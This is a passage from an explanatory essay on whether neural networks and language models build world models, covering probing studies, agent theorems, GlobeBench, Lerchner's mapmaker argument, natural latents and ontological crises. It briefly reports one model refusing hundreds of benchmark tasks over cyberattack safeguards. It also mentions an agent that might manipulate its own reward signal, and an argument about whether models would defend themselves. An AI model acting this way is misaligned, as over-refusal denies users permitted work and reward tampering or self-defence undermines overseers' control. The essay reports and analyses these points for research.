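The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose top predicted moves were legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. A network of the same design with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the transformer more likely to extrapolate from the board.

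The networks seemed to group together different boards that allowed the same legal moves. One network, fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often put discs in the wrong places, but the boards it produced still allowed the right set of moves. This partial information about the board was useful for some other tasks. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the network without Othello training. The probe therefore shows that the transformer has a model, though a weak and partial one.

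The researchers based their main experiment on the step from Johannes Kepler's work to Isaac Newton's. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. The fit between its predictions and the true positions was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

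In Newton's physics, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how they will move. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on these quantities. The network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and its answers differed for orbits whose states were very similar.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its other predictions were poor. In a larger version with thousands of simulated solar systems, they took five samples of the network's predictions about the strength of the force. For each sample they ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the numbers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The search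 found these formulas instead:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five leave out distance. As a check, the researchers repeated the search with a simple method that predicts from the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

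Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But the samples were all drawn at random from one network's predictions about the same solar systems. The formulas may differ between samples only because no simple formula fits those predictions. Either way, the network did not use Newton's law to extrapolate.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to the design of the network. The 2025 experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word in a language. The network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

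Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up later. They used probes to look for physical quantities inside the networks. A network that received 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with a fit of about 0.998, and the force less precisely, at about 0.9. A network that received only the two latest positions showed the reverse pattern, with a fit of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

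The network with the longer history, which encoded Kepler's ellipses, also predicted orbits more accurately. A network that fails a test for Newton's model may therefore have another model, and an ellipse describes an orbit well even if it is little use for other problems. Liu and colleagues measured what the networks encoded, not how they handled new tasks, so their result doesn't show that the redesigned networks would pass the inductive bias probe.

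All these networks were small by current standards, and each learned only one kind of sequence. Their failures show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent model, but they don't show that language models trained on far more varied data have the same limits.

### What competence implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof relies on assumptions about the environment, the goals and the agent.

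The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state, called a transition probability, never changes.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, to be achieved in order, or a set of alternatives, any of which will do. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either complete the steps of a repair or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of goals in its longest sequence.

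The agent is competent if, for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best any agent could achieve. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. It must also choose the same action whenever it has the same goal and history. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about its design, training or rationality.

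Under these premises, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

As a simplified example of how an observer could extract the estimate, suppose a robot can try to ford a stream. The observer lets it choose between two goals, succeeding in at most k of its next ten attempts or succeeding in more than k, and the robot's first action commits it to one of them. If it chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less, and "at most k" when k is 7 or more, then its chance of getting across on each attempt must be about 0.7. A robot whose choices didn't reflect this number would choose badly for some values of k. The premises about the environment are needed because the robot must be able to return to the bank and try again with the same odds.

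The model becomes more accurate as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. When n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error for a transition of probability 0.5 is at most about 0.075. For a transition of probability 0.01, the error is at most about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Even a very competent agent may therefore have no information about whether a rare event can happen.

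When n is 1, the formula gives no useful limit. A second theorem shows that a better proof wouldn't help, because an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step while its choices reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

The theorem doesn't apply to a system that doesn't meet its premises, so it can't show whether such a system has a world model. The Manhattan networks are not counterexamples, because the researchers tested them only on giving directions to a single destination, not on the range of goals the theorem requires. To apply the theorem to a language model that does well on many tasks, someone would first have to show that it is competent across the right range of goals, in an environment that meets the other conditions. *General Agents Contain World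 Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions and extends the result to less general agents.

The theorem also shows only that an observer could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, not that some part of the agent represents them. And because the observer supplies the list of states used to define the goals, the result can't show that the agent itself divides the world into those states.

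### Tests of language models up to 2026

Studies in 2024 and 2025 found similar weaknesses in language models. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 on this version of the same-state test.

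In a small experiment for the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a prompt listed a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without labeling the numbers as forces. Within one solar system the strength of the force depends only on distance, so an inverse-square law would have been enough to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newer models have since replaced all three.

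*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models, including several of the strongest then available. Each of its 1,632 tasks gives the model a record of actions in an environment, such as a database, a program or a game, and the environment's response to each. The model must predict the response to one more action. The researchers found the correct answer to each task by carrying out the action. In the scheme of Chu and colleagues, this task calls for a predictor. A simulator would also carry each error forward into its later predictions.

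OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 49.6%, followed by SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved. The average success rate was 43% when the action changed nothing and the model only had to predict what it returned, but 5% when the action also changed something the command didn't name, as when deleting a library member's account cancels her reservations. Every model also did worse when the answer depended on an event more than 40 turns earlier. On the 952 tasks with both difficulties, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 33.5% of the time, while the median for the other 19 models was 2.2%. So most current models still have great trouble keeping track of a changing environment over a long history, though the strongest has much less.

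The size of the problem is harder to judge. Almost all the tasks with unnamed effects (945 of 977) were of one synthetic type with a long history, so the test can't separate the difficulty of unnamed effects from that of a long history. Human reviewers checked few tasks of this type. Refusals also counted as failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 tasks, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and scored 26.4% overall. It succeeded on about 45% of the tasks it answered, though these may have been easier than the rest. The researchers work for Patronus AI, whose own model was in the test, but it came 19th, so they had little to gain from the ranking.

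GlobeBench also tests only the models' predictions. More than half of the wrong answers contained at least one incorrect value, which a model could produce by tracking the right things and then making an arithmetic mistake. Probing the model's internal states might distinguish such mistakes from a failure to track the right things, but GlobeBench doesn't do this.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, report a larger gap, but their evidence is weaker. In a game they invented, language models won about 11% of the time, compared with about 79% for agents trained with reinforcement learning. But those agents had practised the game and received its exact state, while the language models had only text. The comparison shows that practice and exact state information help, but it doesn't show that language models lack a world model.

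Neither of these 2026 tests measures how a model extrapolates from a few examples of a new task, as the inductive bias probe does. The full probe involves applying a model to many new datasets. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the companies' models and found the full probe too expensive to run on them. So there is much better evidence about how well current frontier models predict than about what they would do with a new law of motion or a closed road.

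## The objection that people make the maps and AI only uses them

A critic could accept that a network tracks every disc on an Othello board and still deny that it has made a map of the board. Ink on paper is a map only to someone who can read it, and the critic holds that the same is true of activity in a chip. If so, a person and an AI system never share a model, because only the person has one and the system is just the medium it is recorded in.

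*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) makes the recent argument closest to this objection. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says the conclusions are his own. The paper appeared in March and had 28,304 downloads by late April, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

### Lerchner's argument

Philosophers commonly hold that a machine carries out a computation when its physical changes mirror the computation's steps. Suppose the laws of physics take a machine from state p to state p′, and the rules of a program lead from an abstract state A to another, A′. The machine carries out this step if some mapping f matches the states at both ends:

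f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

In a pocket calculator, p might be a pattern of voltages and A the number 7. Lerchner asks where f is. The voltages would change in the same way if nobody read them as numbers, so he places f in the mind of whoever does the reading. His argument has three premises:

1. The physical processes in a machine are continuous. A voltage can rise smoothly from 2.0 to 2.1 volts.
2. A continuous process counts as computation only if something divides its states into a finite set of meaningful symbols, such as 0 and 1.
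3. Only an agent that has experiences can make this division. Lerchner calls such an agent the mapmaker.

He concludes that every computation depends on an experiencing agent that already exists, so no computation, however complex, can produce one.

Lerchner accepts that a circuit can settle at a stable voltage by itself, but he argues that it can't make 5 volts mean 1. To give the voltage that meaning, an agent must first form a concept, for instance by seeing many red things and extracting what they have in common, and then assign a physical token to it. Lerchner thinks that a program that groups pictures of red things without human labels doesn't have the concept of red, because the experience of red is part of the concept.

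This is a conclusion about consciousness. Lerchner allows that a machine could be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up and never because of the program it runs. To conclude that AI systems can't make maps, a critic needs a further premise:

4. Only an agent that has experiences can make a map.

Lerchner defines a mapmaker as an agent with experiences, which hides the gap. But he seems to reject premise 4 in the ordinary sense of "map", because he writes that neural networks "can construct sophisticated internal maps". He denies that such maps give a network any experience of what they describe.

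### Whether computation needs a reader

Some AI researchers hold that arguments like this don't apply to neural networks, because they work with continuous quantities instead of symbols. Lerchner answers that a chip stores each quantity as one of a finite set of numbers, and that even an analogue chip needs someone to decide which of its states count as the output. He grants that physics may be discrete at the smallest scale, but on his account a machine with naturally separate states would still need someone to give them meaning.

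Premise 2 conflicts with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic view, which defines computation by the physical states that a mechanism's own organization distinguishes, whether or not those states mean anything. Lerchner replies that this doesn't settle which computation the mechanism carries out, since the same series of voltages could encode a melody, the melody backwards or a stream of share prices. A more exact example is a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage means "true", but "or" if high voltage means "false".

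In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner against more recent mechanistic views. They accept that a good computational description must fit the parts of the mechanism and their causal relations. But they argue that somebody still has to choose what counts as a state and where the system ends, because the physical facts alone don't determine either.

Bishop and Nasuto are probably right that reading a circuit involves choices, but so does every description. Ines may divide the hills into grid squares or into streams and ridges, and nothing in the rock makes one division correct, but her map can still be wrong about where the bridge is. Both readings of the circuit likewise describe one pattern of cause and effect, which would exist even if nobody had named the voltages. Bishop and Nasuto trace their argument to Korzybski's distinction between map and territory.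 But his condition that the two have similar structure counts against their argument, because a machine's states can meet it without a reader.

But similar structure isn't enough to make something a map. Someone free to choose any mapping could match the cracks in a ceiling to the layout of the hills. A map must therefore differ from the ceiling in how something uses its structure.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about brains. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* defends *The Idealized Mind* (2025), a book that treats neural computation as an idealized model and argues that the philosopher Frances Egan mistakes that model for the brain. Egan denies this. If the book is right, people's maps don't come from computation either, which Lerchner would welcome. But then an agent can have maps even when computation is only a way of describing it, so showing that computation is only a way of describing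 a machine wouldn't show that the machine has no maps.

### Whether actions can give a system's states meaning

The reply to premise 3 most relevant to maps is that a system's own actions can determine what its states stand for. Suppose a search drone has an internal state that turns on over water and makes the drone climb. When the state fails to turn on, the drone gets wet, and its training adjusts the connection. If an engineer labelled the state "share prices", the drone would still use it to avoid water, because the state's role in the drone's behaviour, unlike the label, doesn't depend on a reader.

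John Searle answered an early version of this reply in 1980. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are good, but he understands none of them. Defenders of machine understanding suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, which would connect the symbols to the world. As Bishop and Nasuto recount, Searle replied that the camera only passes the man more symbols he doesn't understand. Searle added that the suggestion abandons the claim that understanding consists only of manipulating symbols. That is a fair point against his opponents, but someone who thinks the drone has a map because of its connection to water never made that claim.

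Lerchner follows Searle closely. A robot's sensors turn light or heat into voltages and then into numbers, its program manipulates the numbers, and its motors turn the results back into forces. The program therefore handles only numbers. He uses "transduction fallacy" for the assumption that these numbers could produce experience because they came from sensors. Yet he agrees that a robot solves the problem of reference, meaning that its internal symbols can map onto things outside it. This is a large concession for premise 4. If the drone's state refers to water, and the drone corrects that state when it fails, then the drone has much of what people ordinarily want from a map.

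Kiverstein et al. set a higher standard in *The FEP and Artificial Agency*. They take the problem of meaning to be how to build agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. The drone doesn't meet this standard, since it avoids water only because its designers wanted it to. One proposal is that self-sustaining habits of movement and perception could give an artificial agent its own goals, much as staying alive gives goals to an animal. But a surveyor can make an excellent map of land she cares nothing about, for a client who chose what to put on it. Whether a map matters to its maker may depend on the maker having its own goals, but that is a separate question from whether it is a map.

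Critics also object that Lerchner builds experience into his definition of a concept, and so assumes his conclusion. They ask why the mapmaker couldn't be another layer of processing in the brain. Lerchner answers that the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a part of the brain that reads symbols, and that the organism's metabolism filters its surroundings into distinct states without any act of choice. This avoids an endless series of inner readers but weakens premise 3. If an organism can divide up the world because of how its body works, he needs to explain why no machine could do so through its own workings.

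His reason is that an organism's physical make-up produces experience, but he doesn't say which physical conditions are sufficient. He claims that he needs only an account of computation, not a complete theory of consciousness. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts the argument in full but finds three of his conditions for being a mapmaker underspecified. Critics think he can't rule out experience in a machine without a positive account of what produces it.

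Lerchner argues that if a robot's chip had experiences, it would have them because of its material, whatever program it ran. But different programs cause different physical events in the same chip, and experience might depend on those events. A neuron's material also stays much the same while its activity changes. So even if computation is only a description, the physical process it describes could still be the right kind for experience.

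Simulation raises the same issue in a more familiar form. Searle observed that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and Lerchner adds that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose. The two sides dispute whether simulated thinking is more like simulated rain or more like simulated arithmetic, which gives real answers. Maps are an easier case, because a computer's copy of a map will guide a walker as well as the paper one did.

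Lerchner expects AI systems to imitate conscious behaviour ever more closely, so his argument also yields no prediction about what they will fail to do. No test of how well a system finds lost hikers could count for or against it. *Questioning Computationalism* describes a related argument by a thinker named Sahil, who holds that because a program can run on many kinds of hardware, it has no ties to any of them. He infers that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very willfully, which observers could test.

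### Large models as cultural technologies

A critic can deny that AI systems make maps without taking a position on consciousness. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. It argues against seeing the models primarily as intelligent agents.

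Their account rests on how these technologies compress what people know. The market price of coffee summarizes the decisions of countless buyers and sellers, who can act on it without understanding how farmers grow it. Such summaries leave things out, sometimes with disastrous results. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Large models compress text and images in a similar way. Unlike a library catalogue, they can also recombine what they compress, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery prose.

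In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view, if Ines asks a language model where lost hikers go, she shares a model with the rescuers and guidebook authors whose reports trained the language model, which is the medium. An answer that matches her beliefs is no more remarkable than a library book that does, and she should ask whose records the language model compresses and what the compression lost. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones, so unusual hikers are the most likely to be left out.

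The medium could still help people share models with each other. If Ines and Tom have both read the same guidebook and each knows that the other has, its advice can work like a public event. A chatbot works less well for this because its answers vary with the wording of the question and the conversation so far, so Ines can't assume that Tom got the same answer she did.

Farrell and colleagues contrast this with people and other animals, who perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models, revise them as evidence accumulates, and set new goals. The contrast fits a language model that only predicts text. It fits less well where a system can learn from the results of its actions, which may contradict existing records. The laboratory programs in Chu and colleagues' survey run experiments and revise their models when the results disagree with them. The Overcooked agents that practised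 with copies of themselves developed ways of sharing a kitchen that nobody had written down for them.

Farrell and colleagues anticipate such cases. They say that some systems, in robotics for example, attempt this kind of truth-finding and that an artificial system could in principle succeed, but that all such systems were still very far from human abilities in 2025. They also hold that making large models bigger won't turn them into agents. Both claims can be true of a language model by itself but misleading about the systems people build with one. Suppose a language model sends a drone to check the bridge, receives a picture showing that the bridge is gone, and plans a new route. The model got its first map from the guidebooks, then used the picture to correct it. The comparison with a library would be right if the model ignored the picture and kept routing walkers over the bridge.

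A correction may also last only as long as the task. Unless the system stores what the picture showed or its developers use it in training, the system will start its next conversation with the old information about the bridge. A map-maker in Farrell and colleagues' full sense would keep what it learned.

People also get most of their maps from others. Ines has never surveyed the hills and trusts the map she bought. Farrell and colleagues stress how much people depend on learning from one another, but add that imitation would be pointless if nobody ever discovered anything new. So the objection contrasts making maps with using them, but people do both.

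### Language models as unusual active inference agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AI, starts from the opposite comparison. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he explains a paper he wrote with colleagues that treats language models as unusual members of a category that includes living creatures. The category comes from active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain how agents perceive and act.

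According to active inference, the brain constantly runs a world model that predicts its sensory signals, rather than building up a description of the world from those signals, as in the older picture of perception. It passes back only the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the signal. An agent that predicts a cup of tea in its hand but feels none can reduce the error by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup.

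Some predictions must resist revision, or a freezing animal would come to expect the cold. Kulveit dislikes the theory's term for these, "fixed priors", because they work more like goals than like priors in the usual sense. Filan objects that beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, while desires lead agents to change the world, and that an agent that only wanted to see the cup it predicted could look at a picture of one. Kulveit answers that the agent works out which muscle positions are most likely, given that it will soon hold the cup, and then moves accordingly. This explains how a prediction could guide movement, but less clearly why the agent shouldn't settle for the picture. Kulveit says that prediction in perception is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but that extending the idea to action is more controversial.

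In this framework, the text that a language model learns to predict is its sensory input. During its initial training the model only perceives, since nothing it does changes the text. Once people use the model, its outputs become actions, because people publish them or follow the advice in them. These actions change the world, and some of the changes show up in the text used to train later models. A person who moves her hand sees the result at once, but Kulveit argues that for a language model the loop from acting back to learning is not really closed, or at least not fast.

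The loop can make an inaccurate map look accurate, or even make it become accurate. Suppose lost hikers are equally likely to end up at a hut or beside a stream, but rescuers rely on a language model's estimate that 80% go to huts. The rescuers concentrate on the huts. Of the next 100 lost hikers, they find and write up 40 of the 50 at huts, but only 10 of the 50 beside streams. Since 80% of the hikers in their reports were at huts, a later model trained on the reports will learn the same figure. It will predict the reports well but be wrong about where lost hikers end up. If the hikers also read the estimate, and 80 of the next 100 go to a hut because of it, the estimate will become correct.

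In both cases the model's output reduced the error in predicting later text, though this didn't have to be the model's goal. When only the reports changed, the map no longer reflected the territory, as in Hayakawa's maps of maps. But when the hikers changed their plans, the territory itself changed to match the map. A rescuer could find out which had happened by searching the streams, but a model that learned only from the reports couldn't distinguish the two cases.

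So the speed of the loop matters more than whether the theory is right about brains. Developers now also train language models by reward on tasks such as programming, where the model writes a program, a test shows whether it works, and training adjusts the model. This closes the loop for tasks that developers can test. For most of what people ask about, such as other people, politics or the weather in the hills, the results still come back slowly, through records that mix the model's own effects with everything else.

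Kulveit also speculates that language gives people a second world model, learned from culture, alongside the one they get from moving and seeing. This would make people more like language models, since part of the human map would come from the same source as the model's. A language model would still lack the part that a child builds by, for example, dropping things.

### Which kinds of sharing need experience

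"Making a map" can therefore mean two things. In a functional sense, a system makes a map if it builds a structure that corresponds to its surroundings, uses it to predict or act, and corrects it when it fails. In a stronger sense, the map must also mean something to its maker, who has experiences of what it describes. Lerchner's argument is about the stronger sense. The cultural technology view is mostly about the functional one, and its proponents doubt that large models correct their maps enough.

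Two models can match without map-making in either sense, just as two printed copies of the same map match perfectly. A language model that has only compressed what people wrote can likewise match Ines's model of the hills.

Mutually known models also require the parties to know that their models match. If knowing requires experience, no system without experience can reach this grade. But in the rescue on the ledge, Ines only needed Tom to be likely enough to climb, whatever climbing felt like to him. An AI system in Tom's place would need to keep track of what Ines knows and act on it reliably, and both are functional abilities.

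Building a model jointly requires functional map-making on both sides, so the doubts of Farrell and Kulveit apply here. A system can be limited in two ways that have nothing to do with experience. If it can't revise its model, it can repeat Ines's correction but not use it. If its revisions last for only one conversation, so will any model it builds with her.

Experience could matter when the model is about experience itself. If Ines says that the cold on the ledge frightened her, an AI system might predict everything she does next, and so match her model of how frightened people behave. But if Lerchner is right, the system would lack what she knows about the fear from having felt it.

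## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Two agents can both make and correct maps but mark different things on them. If one searcher thinks in grid squares and another in streams, they can translate by pointing to places on the ground. Translation is harder when the agents differ about hidden causes, because neither can point to what they mean.

### Same predictions, different hidden causes

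Suppose Ines and Tom study the records of two rain gauges, one east of the hills and one west. Both gauges are wet on 41% of days and both are dry on another 41%. Only the east gauge is wet on 9% of days, and only the west gauge is wet on the remaining 9%. In Ines's model, a storm covers the hills on half of all days, and each gauge is wet on 90% of stormy days and dry on 90% of the others. Tom's model has no storms, only an east gauge that is wet on half of all days and a west gauge that matches it 82% of the time.

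Both models predict exactly the recorded percentages, so further readings won't help decide between them. But Ines can't translate "storm" into Tom's terms. His closest concept is a wet east gauge, and in her model there is no storm on one in ten of the days when that gauge is wet.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) credits the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularizing the point that models with radically different internal structures can make the same testable predictions. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) retells his better-known example about language. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage in the life of a rabbit". All three meanings fit anything the speaker might do.

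The gauges and the rabbit raise different problems. Ines's concept of a storm carries information that Tom's model lacks. The candidate meanings of "gavagai" all carry the same information, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics applies to the gauge problem.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Ines can be sure that Tom's latent variables determine hers, whatever his are. They assume both agents make the same predictions about some data and divide it into the same parts, such as the east gauge's record, X₁, and the west gauge's record, X₂. They call a latent Λ "natural" if it meets two conditions.

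Mediation requires that the latent explain the whole connection between the parts. For anyone who knows the latent, the parts are independent, so learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires that each part reveal the latent by itself, so that it is still recoverable when the other part is missing:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Ines's storm meets the mediation condition because each gauge errs independently of the other, but it fails the redundancy condition because a single gauge is wrong about the storm one day in ten. If each gauge instead took 100 separate readings a day, each with a 90% chance of being right, the majority of either gauge's readings would almost never be wrong, so the storm would come very close to being a natural latent.

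The core theorem is that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that each part reveals on its own. Suppose Tom's latent L mediates, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given L, and Ines's latent Λ is redundant, so X₁ and X₂ each reveal it. If Λ could still take more than one value once L is fixed, learning X₁ would reveal Λ and so rule out some values of X₂, which contradicts their independence. Each value of Tom's latent therefore leaves only one possible value for Ines's.

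With 100 readings a day, Tom can still refuse to believe in storms and explain the west gauge's record by the east gauge's. But the east gauge's record now shows whether there was a storm, so anyone who knows the value of Tom's latent can work out the value of hers.

The theorem also holds approximately. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for certainty. If m is the dependence that remains between the parts for someone who knows L, and r is the most uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who sees only one part, then the uncertainty about Λ for someone who knows L is at most

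H(Λ | L) ≤ m + 2r

With one reading a day, r is 0.47 bits for Ines's storm, and m is 0 because Tom's latent mediates exactly. The limit is therefore 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because the storm's total uncertainty is only 1 bit. With 100 readings, both r and the limit are practically zero.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to translate. Tom could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂, or he could likewise use X₂. So if every latent Tom might choose determines Ines's latent, hers must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Other concepts may still translate if Tom happens to think as Ines does.

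The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Tom's latent may carry information that Ines's model lacks, such as which gauge needs repair. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

### A coin of unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times.

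The coin's bias mediates between the two batches, meaning that someone who knew it exactly would learn nothing about one batch by looking at the other. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, meaning that it can be determined exactly from the first batch and usually from the second too. This is because a coin that favours heads will nearly always give a majority of heads in both.

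The exception is a coin that is almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases lie that close to 1/2. For those coins, the first batch's majority has about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average over all coins should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two batches' errors separately reduces this bound to 0.058 bits.

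If Carol treated each flip as a separate part of the data, the redundancy condition would fail badly, because a single flip gives little information about which side has the majority. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping observations into large parts.

The majority isn't a natural latent, since it doesn't explain the whole connection between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have close to 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't imply that. The exact bias does explain the connection, but no finite batch is enough to determine it exactly. Carol could round the bias. Coarser rounding makes it easier to recover but leaves more of the connection unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell accept that interesting natural latents are usually approximate. One of their best examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be estimated accurately from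 any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent.

### People and AI systems as the two agents

A person and an AI system don't observe the same data. Ines feels the rain, while a language model has read reports of it. The theorem requires only that the two agents agree about some data, which could be the written log of the gauges. But it then applies only to concepts that explain the log, not to anything Ines knows from being out in the rain.

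Tom and Ines don't make the same predictions either. A rule in the appendix of *Natural Latents* implies that a small disagreement adds only a small error. But the paper's measure of disagreement becomes infinite if Tom rules out something that Ines thinks possible, and then the theorem gives no limit on the error. Vitali and Banaji found this kind of gap between language models and people over whether nurses ever perform surgery.

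Even where the premises hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and it may be too complicated for anyone to find. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents must still do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents. A translation also doesn't imply that a system uses the concept. "Intersection" was translatable for the Manhattan networks, since a probe could usually find it, but the directions they gave were often inconsistent with it.

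The rabbit also survives the theorem. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" determine each other, so the mathematics treats them as the same latent.

The theorem doesn't determine how many concepts are natural latents. The natural abstraction hypothesis adds the empirical claim that most of the concepts people find useful meet the conditions at least approximately, so many kinds of agent would arrive at the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect this. Any latent that explains the connection between two parts must contain at least the information in the natural latent, so a system that can pass along only a little information will tend to keep that and drop the rest. A natural latent is also the most information that each part reveals on its own, so a system that has to cope with missing inputs will tend to track it.

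The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. Researchers also find structures inside neural networks that people can interpret. But babies share a human brain with the adults who teach them, and most of the networks learned from data that people made, so both facts would be unsurprising even if the hypothesis were false.

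Some useful concepts look like poor candidates for natural latents. Whether a hiker is trespassing, for example, depends on who owns the land, so no footprint or photograph reveals it, whereas every view of a hut shows that it is a hut. A system that learns from human writing might still acquire the concept of trespassing, because many separate texts use the word in the same way. "Trespassing" would then be a natural latent of the texts, but not of the hills. Success with language models is therefore weak evidence about how an AI system without human records would divide the world into concepts.

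### Goals stated in terms of an old model

Failures of translation matter most when someone has stated a goal in the old terms. Demski and Garrabrant describe an "ontological crisis", in which a better description of the world leaves out the things an agent's goals refer to. De Blanc (2011) treated this problem earlier and more formally in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The paper describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to evaluate a state of the world.

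De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensations, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because the designers care about the room and not the signal, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

He proposes instead to translate the goal. For each state in the new model, his method assigns probabilities to states in the old one. It looks for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. For example, to predict the result of a step in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, take the step there, and translate back. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it translates into.

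De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation found in ten runs of a simple search matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, because only the new right-hand end translates into the old one.

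The example is easy because the agent can see when it is at the end. If its goal had been to stand in the second place, the same translation would have given the new second place full value and the middle place about half, and no fact about the corridor makes that right or wrong. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

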